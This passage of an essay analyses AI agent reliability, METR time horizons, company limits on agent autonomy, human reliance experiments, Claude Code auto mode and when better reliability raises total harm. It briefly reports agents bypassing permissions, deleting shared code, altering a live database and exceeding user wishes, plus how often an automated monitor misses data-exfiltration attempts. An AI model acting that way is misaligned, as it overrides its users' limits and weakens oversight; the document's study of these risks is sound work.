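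An 80% success rate is far too low for unreviewed payments. Extending the curve through the two figures for Claude Mythos Preview gives a horizon of about 70 minutes at 90% success and about four minutes at 99%, but the 99% figure is little better than a guess. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so the true 99% horizon could be far from four minutes.

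Marcus complains that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance, and he is right that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have done so. If that holds, the length of work that people can safely leave to an agent is growing about as fast as the 50% horizon, but from a much lower level.

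Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is uncertain and may be higher than the headline figure, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR's tasks are also easier for agents than most paid work, because they are self-contained and software can score them automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them penalize mistakes. In an accounts department, by contrast, one wrong account number can undo an otherwise perfect task. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that 80% horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmarks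 imply. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research were also getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such work is hard to delegate because models do it worse and because an expert has to check each result, since no program can tell good work from bad.

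### How companies limit the agents they use

Pan and colleagues provide the fullest evidence of how companies respond to unreliable agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses from practitioners. Their main survey results come from 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use.

Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team had fixed the sequence of work in advance. An agent for insurance claims, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each part but can't change the plan. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and it worked in a sandbox where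 automated tests checked its code.

According to Pan and colleagues, reliability is the main obstacle to developing agents, but teams still get them into production by limiting what the agents can do and where they can do it. Six of the teams the researchers interviewed gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live software and proposes repairs, which engineers carry out. Three teams used sandboxes, including one whose agent rewrites code in a copy of the system and merges the changes only after software has verified them. Another team built a layer of simplified tools between its agent and the live system.

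Most of these measures, such as a spending limit, reduce the loss from a mistake, while the ten-step limit keeps errors from accumulating. These measures don't always work. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

Ritchie and colleagues at the data company Surge AI interpret the ten-step limit as a sign of what agents can't yet do. In their tests in late 2025, even the best model failed about 40% of 150 workplace tasks. If each task took ten steps, the model would have succeeded at about 95% of steps, and a limit of ten would be generous. But they measured whole tasks rather than steps, so we can't tell from their results where the limit should be. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study had other reasons to keep runs short, including the time and money that long runs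 take.

The survey evidence that reliability is the main obstacle is weaker than it sounds. Of 29 respondents, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their biggest challenge, but that category includes speed, scalability and limits on computing resources as well as reliability. The interviews give better support, since many teams said their agents made more errors on complex tasks or couldn't be tested properly without experts.

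A more serious limit for the question of release is that a sample of deployed systems can't show which systems were never released because they were unreliable, such as an agent that would be worth buying only if it could run a hundred steps alone. The interviewers' topics included whether a team had abandoned a system and why, but all 20 agents they studied were in production or final pilots. The study shows that restricting autonomy lets some unreliable agents into use, but not how many others would remain unusable under any restriction.

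Pan and colleagues found that prototypes and research systems run for tens of steps, or have no explicit limit, more often than production systems do. They infer that teams tighten control as an agent approaches production. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if teams never changed their limits and the agents with loose ones failed to reach production. Distinguishing these explanations would require following projects from prototype to deployment or abandonment.

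The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and, in the interviews, towards teams in the Americas. All the data come from 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed. Some teams may have loosened their limits since then because of newer models.

### What improved between 2024 and 2026

Average accuracy is a poor guide for customers deciding which of these restrictions they could lift. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency, robustness, predictability and severity separately, using 12 metrics on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

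Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. Other researchers had found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions and also received five rewordings of the instructions. The researchers made tools fail at random with 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task. Another AI model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each breach was.

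Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. All the models remained inconsistent, often failing a task they had completed on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach the same problem. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request.

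Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but many models remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Recent models also got better at telling their own successes from their failures on τ-bench, but from such a low level that only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave confidence scores useful for identifying failures. On GAIA, most models had a modest ability to tell the two apart, but it had not improved and had declined in some of the newest models.

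Recent models also broke fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount, the error an accounts department would most want to avoid.

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and 26 airline tasks are few. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and other software might change the results. Where they could, they removed the deliberate randomness from the models' answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than in these tests.

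They make four recommendations. Researchers should test agents repeatedly under changing conditions, and developers should design agents for reliability as well as capability. Organisations should consider reliability scores when deciding on deployment, for instance by requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to production. Reliability requirements should also rise with autonomy. Under the checking rule, an agent allowed to make $50,000 payments without review needs a failure rate a hundred times lower than one allowed to make $500 payments without review.

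A minimum reliability score for entering production could determine either whether a system is released or how much authority it receives, depending on who applies it. An accounts department could use the score to decide when its own agent may make payments, which would limit the agent's authority. The agent's developer could instead use it to decide when to start selling the agent, which would make the score a condition of release. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use good scores to justify premature deployment, and that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

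### Which improvement would justify removing which check

Each kind of reliability lets a customer relax a different control. If the average failure rate falls, the customer can raise the spending limit for every invoice. The other improvements let the customer drop particular checks even if the average stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest how much recent models have improved on each kind.

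| What improves | Check a customer could drop | Progress in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated review of a job the agent has already done correctly | Little |
| Robustness | Fresh trials after a change of format or wording | Good for formats, uneven for wording |
| Calibration | Separate audits to estimate the failure rate | Noticeable, but many still overconfident |
| Telling successes from failures | Review of the work the agent is most confident about | Uneven |
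| Severity of failures | Approval of actions that could do serious damage | Fewer breaches, rare serious ones remain |

Confidence scores that separate successes from failures probably save the most money. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 2% of 10,000 invoices, each uncaught error costs $500, and a clerk catches 80% of errors at $3 a check. Without useful scores, the clerk has to check every invoice, which costs $30,000, and still misses 40 errors, which cost another $20,000.

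Now suppose the agent's scores divide the same invoices into 8,000 that fail 0.25% of the time and 2,000 that fail 9% of the time. The larger group's failure rate is below the 0.75% threshold, so the customer checks only the smaller group. Checking costs $6,000, and the 56 errors that get through cost $28,000. Her total cost falls from $50,000 to $34,000, and 80% of the invoices no longer need review, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

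Calibration alone would not identify the 2,000 invoices that need attention. An accurate failure rate for the whole pile is enough to decide only whether to check all of it or none of it.

Some companies already divide work this way. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have a second AI model score each response, send the low-scoring ones to experts, and check a random sample of the rest. Teams need the random sample to discover whether the scores have stopped working. Having the clerk check 200 of the 8,000 high-confidence invoices each year would cost $600. At a failure rate of 0.25%, the yearly sample would contain about one error every two years, so several in a single year would be a reason to restore the full check.

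Consistency has a more limited use. If the agent handles a supplier's monthly invoice correctly and always treats identical invoices the same way, the clerk can stop reviewing that supplier's bills until something about them changes. But a consistent agent that misreads an invoice will misread it every time, so running it twice and comparing the answers won't reveal the mistake, as it sometimes would with an inconsistent agent.

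Making errors less severe matters most for payments that the customer can't reverse. Suppose an agent makes half as many small errors as before but still occasionally sends $50,000 to the wrong account. Its limit for small payments can be raised, but a person still needs to approve its large ones.

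## Whether trust follows measured reliability

To apply the checking rule, a customer has to know how often her agent fails and act on that figure. Few customers have measured the rate, and people who know it don't always follow the rule.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output without checking it. A clerk who distrusts an AI invoice agent may still approve its payments unread because she has 300 to clear by noon. Surveys mostly measure how people feel about a system, although losses depend on whether they check its output.

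People over-rely on a system when they check it less than its record warrants, and under-rely when they check it more than that or refuse to use it. In the earlier example with $500 payments, the customer should stop checking once the failure rate drops below 0.75%. If she stops while the agent still fails on 2% of invoices, she loses $10 per invoice, whereas checks and the errors they miss would cost $5. On 10,000 invoices a year, the difference is $50,000. If she keeps checking an agent that fails on only 0.5%, she wastes $1 per invoice, or $10,000 a year. Needless checking wastes at most the price of the checks, but the cost of over-reliance grows with the failure rate and the payment size.

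To tell which mistake people are making, a researcher needs to know how reliable the system is. Reliability is hard to establish in ordinary use, but a researcher can set it in an experiment.

### Recruiters who paid less attention to better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included each person's maths ability, so he knew the right answer in every case.

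He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those who had AI how accurate their system was. After 12 practice applications, they assessed 32 more for a bonus that depended on their accuracy. The results below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjust for differences between the groups.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
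|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent about a third less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and were no more accurate. The evidence for the difference in time is statistically strong, although both groups opened about the same number of sections per application. The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker system scored higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

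Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention with a model that resembles the checking rule. In a simple version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and studying an application closely guarantees the right answer, but the effort subtracts 0.2. If the AI is wrong on 25% of applications, following it is worth 0.75 on average and studying is worth 0.8, so the recruiter studies every application and gets them all right. If the AI is wrong on only 15%, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops studying them and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. The recruiter is slightly better off, but the employer gets worse decisions.

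The model overstates the value of human effort in the experiment, where recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, so overruling it lowered their accuracy overall. They paid less attention to the applications and still relied on the AI too little. Recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong overruled it on about 15% of applications, and nearly all of those decisions must have been mistakes.

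Reliance did rise with reliability, from 53% to 74% to 85%, so these recruiters took some account of what they knew about the system's accuracy. But Dell'Acqua had told them the accuracy figures and let them practise with feedback, which is more help than most customers get when they buy an agent. The near-perfect system raised accuracy by about 11 points among recruiters who described themselves as experienced, compared with 17 among the others, because the experienced recruiters were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

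### Losing confidence after seeing an error

People who have watched a system make mistakes may avoid it even when it performs better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

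Participants chose whether a model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Before choosing, some saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose the model's predictions.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model at work chose it less often than those who had not, even though it was always the better forecaster. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both human and model results, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 chose it less often than people who had not seen it at work, and the difference was statistically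 significant in three of the four experiments.

A loss of confidence in the model may explain this. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. The average participant earned $1.38 and would have earned $1.78 by relying on the model, so the mistake cost little. A finance director who goes back to manual payments after one error by a good AI agent would lose far more.

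This reaction is not inevitable, and its strength varied in two later experiments reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022). *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst and his colleagues, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A clerk who can correct an invoice agent's drafts has some of that control, which may help explain why people accept unreliable agents in supervised roles.

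In Dell'Acqua's model, distrust improves decisions because a recruiter who underrates the AI keeps studying the applications. That result depends on the assumption that a careful person is always right. The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study forecast less accurately than the forecasting model they rejected, so their distrust only cost them money. Whether a customer should want a sceptical clerk therefore depends on how well the clerk spots the agent's errors.

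Neither experiment used a language model, and participants in both made one prediction at a time. Someone using a coding agent has to decide how long to let it work unsupervised on a task that may involve dozens of actions. The best data on how people decide this come from a company that sells such an agent.

### How much freedom users give Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from products that customers had built on Claude, where the researchers could see only individual actions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of it.

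They measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, which had barely changed in months. But the longest runs grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast and many people were returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

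People also gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. In this interpretation, new users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that users are paying close attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of the time they did so because Claude was slow,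 stuck or doing too much. More than 90% of runs had no interruption, and the data can't show whether anyone was watching them.

In customers' own products, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks go wrong more often, this looks like the opposite of what the checking rule recommends. But approving every action becomes tedious when a task has hundreds of them, and Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible.

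### Whether there is a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from the study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If that is right, better reliability would not immediately change how people use agents, because people have yet to give them the autonomy that their current reliability allows.

The first argument for an overhang is that the longest runs grew steadily. Anthropic would expect a jump with each release if better models had caused the growth. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product itself improved.

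Steady growth could also occur if trust followed reliability after a delay. When a better model comes out, one user might notice within a day that it makes fewer mistakes, while another might take two months. Across all users, trust would then rise gradually, with no visible jump, even if better models caused the entire increase.

Anthropic's second argument uses data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can intervene less without getting worse results. But it is just as consistent with staff trusting the agent more because it had become more reliable, which would mean that the agent's autonomy was keeping up with its reliability.

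The third argument is based on a comparison between what Claude can do and what it does in practice. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while 99.9% of Claude Code runs ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need. If Claude worked five times as fast as a person, it would do three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the gap would be much smaller. Most customers also would not say that an agent can handle a task it fails half the time.

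Automatic approval may also have risen because Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, and some people who wanted more autonomy from the start took a while to change the setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capability. If a developer changed the default, people would immediately delegate differently, even though the agent was no more reliable.

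Some of the rise may come from which users stay. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the others do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published it. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day, so the users who got that far were unusually enthusiastic.

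Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the idea that customers could safely use its agents more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make a similar case, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An overhang may well exist, particularly for routine programming, where a user can run the code to see if it works. A company could test for one by turning on automatic approval for randomly chosen users and seeing whether their work suffered.

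### Approval fatigue and automated approval

A person who approves each of an agent's actions may not be checking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, and that over time many stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the company calls approval fatigue.

The 93% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A careful user might refuse those five and 65 others that are merely unhelpful. A bored user who refuses 70 at random would also approve 93%, but would let through more than four of the five dangerous requests on average. Telling these users apart requires a record of what they refused, which companies that treat human approval as a safeguard seldom publish.

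Anthropic's auto mode lets a second AI model make most of these decisions. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without approval, since a programmer can easily undo the edits. The second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands, using outside services or changing files elsewhere on the computer. It blocks dangerous actions that the user has not authorised, and the agent then looks for a safer way to do the job.

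Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who had turned approval off, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. That advice bases the AI's authority on a measured error rate, which most users in Anthropic's autonomy study had no way to do themselves.

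An automated check can justify giving an agent more authority even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 2% of invoices and an automated check catches 83% of those errors, the same share as auto mode caught in the 52 real cases. Undetected errors would then reach the clerk on 0.34% of invoices, which is below the 0.75% threshold. The customer could therefore let the agent pay without her, if the errors the check misses are no more expensive than those it catches. Someone who saw only that the clerk had stopped checking might mistakenly conclude that the agent had become more reliable.

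### What developers say and what they do

In surveys of software developers, trust in AI tools has fallen while use has risen. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks about both every year. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), the share of respondents who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%.

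Stated trust fell during that time even though models became more accurate and, on Rabanser and colleagues' measures, slightly more reliable. Dietvorst and colleagues' results offer one possible explanation, since people who used AI more would have seen more of its errors. Developers may also have started using it for harder tasks, or the newer users may have been more sceptical than the early enthusiasts.

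Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, published on 6 October, received about 30,900 responses from 169 countries. Nearly half of respondents said they trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026). TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 65.9% use coding assistants or agents and 17.2% use no AI tools. Among those who use AI daily, 31% spend at least four hours a day with it, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026).

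These answers are closer to the checking rule than a single trust score is, because they separate work that people can verify from decisions where an error would be serious. They can't show whether trust rose or fell in 2026. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use that year and its respondents are not a random sample of developers.

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' scepticism now works as a critical safeguard. Scepticism can be a safeguard only if sceptical developers check the code. In January 2026, the software company Sonar published a survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project.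 At least 48% of respondents therefore distrusted the code to some degree but did not always check it.

Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such a finding. The survey's published figures also don't show which code went unchecked. Of the respondents, 88% used AI for prototypes and 58% used it for critical services. Skipping the check makes sense for most prototypes, where an error may waste a few minutes, but would be reckless for many of the critical services.

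A later survey suggests that checking has grown along with use. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers, as IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reported in November. Among employed developers, 96% used at least one AI tool at work, and 58% of respondents said they had to spend more time reviewing AI's output. Of developers with one or two years' experience, 60% rated AI's solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years.

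That difference could be entirely justified, since a beginner's own code is usually worse. But it also means the people most impressed by AI's work are often the least able to find its mistakes. If a company lets each employee decide how much to check, its least experienced staff may check the least.

### Taking authority back after a failure

Customers and developers can also reduce a system's authority without withdrawing it from sale, as Microsoft did when it limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Code by restricting particular actions. Its internal log records an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic kept Claude Code on sale and designed auto mode to block actions like these unless the user has clearly asked for them.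 Switching to auto mode also cancels any blanket permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

Auto mode can also take back authority during a session. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent must stop and hand control to the user. The system wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so an agent doing nothing wrong would take about 5,000 actions on average to reach 20 blocks. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but an agent that keeps trying variations of the same harmless command could trigger several.

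A fixed limit like this avoids the overreaction that Dietvorst and colleagues observed, because a single error doesn't trigger it. The invoice customer could set one too. If her agent fails on 0.5% of invoices, there is a 39% chance of at least one failure in the first 100, so one error is a poor reason to bring back full checking. The chance of three or more failures is only about 1%, compared with 32% for an agent that fails on 2% of invoices. Three errors in the first 100 would therefore be a good reason to have the clerk review every payment again until the customer knows more.

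## When better reliability reduces total harm and when it does not

A customer who stops checking an agent's work lets through every error it makes, so fewer errors by the agent can still mean more errors that reach the bank. Over any period,

total harm = number of actions × rate of uncaught failure × loss per failure

If the rate of uncaught failure halves, harm falls unless the other two factors together at least double. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency receives three times as many applications because applicants develop their products with AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

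Release mainly affects the number of actions, since an unreleased agent takes none outside the company that developed it. Delegation can affect all three factors, because a customer who trusts the agent more may give it more invoices, drop the checks that caught its failures, or let it make larger payments.

Earlier release can reduce total errors if the product keeps improving. In the fixed-bar example, research brought the invoice agent's release forward by nine months at the same 1% failure rate. A customer who processes 10,000 invoices a year without checking them would have about 54 errors in those nine months. But the failure rate then falls faster than it would have without the research. By about month 55, the customer's total errors are lower than they would have been, and over the product's whole life they come to 108 instead of 144. If improvement stopped on release day, the research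 would add nine months of errors, about 75.

These figures also assume that clerks working by hand make no mistakes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends counting "excess" errors, the number that get through with AI minus the number that get through without it. If clerks mishandle 1% of invoices, releasing an agent with the same failure rate adds no errors.

### When the firm stops checking

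Delegation can increase harm even when the customer acts sensibly. In the running example, an uncaught error costs $500, and a clerk's check costs $3 and catches 80% of errors, so the firm should stop checking once the agent gets fewer than 0.75% of invoices wrong.

| Agent's failure rate | Firm checks? | Cost of uncaught errors per invoice | Total cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | $2.00 | $5.00 |
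| 1% | Yes | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Just above 0.75% | Yes | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Just below 0.75% | No | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| 0.5% | No | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.4% | No | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.15% | No | $0.75 | $0.75 |

When the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the agent makes a quarter as many errors, but all of them get through instead of one in five because the firm has stopped checking. The cost of uncaught errors rises from $2.00 to $2.50 per invoice, although the firm's total cost halves. As the failure rate falls from 0.75%, uncaught errors cost more than the original $2.00 until the rate drops below 0.4%. The rate has to reach 0.15% before they cost $0.75 again, as they did just before the firm stopped checking.

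The jump in harm is large because the clerk is good at catching errors. If she caught only 20% of them, harm would rise by just a quarter when she stopped checking.

If the firm bears all the losses, it comes out ahead by accepting an extra 50 cents of errors to save $3 of a clerk's time. Better reliability can never make such a firm worse off overall if it judges the agent correctly, because it could always keep the checks and have fewer errors.

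### Checking less as errors become rarer

Real reviewers can also check faster or more slowly instead of stopping altogether. Lijo models a reviewer who decides how long to look for an error in an AI draft. The chance of missing an error falls steadily the longer the reviewer looks. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

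Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets through errors in the same 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is. If 8% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer does best to check each one for about 11 minutes, which misses about a tenth of the errors. If only 2% do, about four minutes is best, which misses more than two-fifths. The better AI saves about seven minutes a draft, but the finished drafts contain errors just as often. If the time saved goes into producing more drafts, total harm rises.

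This exact cancellation depends on reviewers reading for a planned time. Lijo calculates that if they instead stop at the first error they find, slightly more drafts get through with an error when the AI is more reliable. The share is 0.84% when the AI errs 2% of the time and 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time.

Reviewers who think the AI is better than it is do worse. In Lijo's model, someone who underestimates a high error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the benefit of a better AI similarly depends on whether workers misjudge its ability.

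Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer checking figures in briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This is not direct evidence about people, though recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also paid less attention when their AI was more accurate.

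A check can also become less effective while the firm still pays for it. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. If the agent's failure rate fell from 2% to 1% but the clerk's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, uncaught failures would rise from 0.4% to 0.5% of invoices.

Paying for results does not easily solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, keeping them diligent costs more and more as the AI improves. At a 2% failure rate, the clerk's check changes the outcome on 1.6% of invoices, so she would need a bonus of about $188 for each correct payment to make $3 of effort per invoice worthwhile. At 0.5%, she would need $750. A firm would do better to add known errors to the invoices and pay her for finding them, which would also mean she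 encounters errors more often.

An agent can take more actions than even a diligent clerk has time to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the supply of AI labour grows with computing power while oversight is limited by people, so people can verify a shrinking share of the work. Suppose the firm's invoices double to 20,000, the clerk still has time for 10,000, and the agent's failure rate halves to 1%. The clerk misses 20 errors in the half she checks, and the unchecked half contains another 100. In total, 120 errors get through, three times the 40 that got through before.

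### Losses that fall on outsiders

A misdirected payment may leave a supplier without money to pay its staff. Suppose the firm bears only $250 of the $500 loss and suppliers bear the rest. The firm then stops checking once the agent fails on fewer than 1.5% of invoices. If it bore the full loss, it would keep checking until the failure rate fell below 0.75%.

If the agent fails on 1.2% of invoices, the firm's own cost per invoice is $3.60 with checks and $3.00 without them, so the firm stops checking. This saves the firm $0.60 per invoice but raises suppliers' losses by $2.40, from $0.60 to $3.00.

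Better reliability can now leave the firm and its suppliers worse off overall. At a 2% failure rate, the firm checks, and their combined cost is $5.00 per invoice. At 1.2%, the firm stops checking, and the combined cost rises to $6.00. Any improvement from 2% to a rate between 1% and 1.5% has this effect.

If the firm had to compensate its suppliers in full, its threshold would return to 0.75%. Rules that apply to only one company can work less well. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, as the invoice company might. In the model, weak safety rules on the specialist alone can reduce safety, while stronger rules on both companies can improve both safety and performance.

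Developers also impose risks on one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing to build highly advanced AI and assumes that each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. His scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, an illustrative figure taken from another group's worked example. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every laboratory's computing power cuts the risk to 53.6%. A common rule on speed, set in the laboratories' joint interest, cuts it to 4.1%. The exact numbers deserve little weight, but safety work helps in this model even though the race continues. Including losses to the public, which Gan leaves out, would strengthen the case for slowing down.

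### Offsetting behaviour in cars

Economists use the term "offsetting behaviour" for the extra risks people take because something has become safer. The best-known claim about it concerns American car safety rules from the mid to late 1960s. These required seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths and found the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks.

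According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman thought that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the regulations' effect on occupants. If so, pedestrians were like the unpaid suppliers, since drivers used the added safety to travel faster and left other people with some of the harm. Robertson noted that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths.

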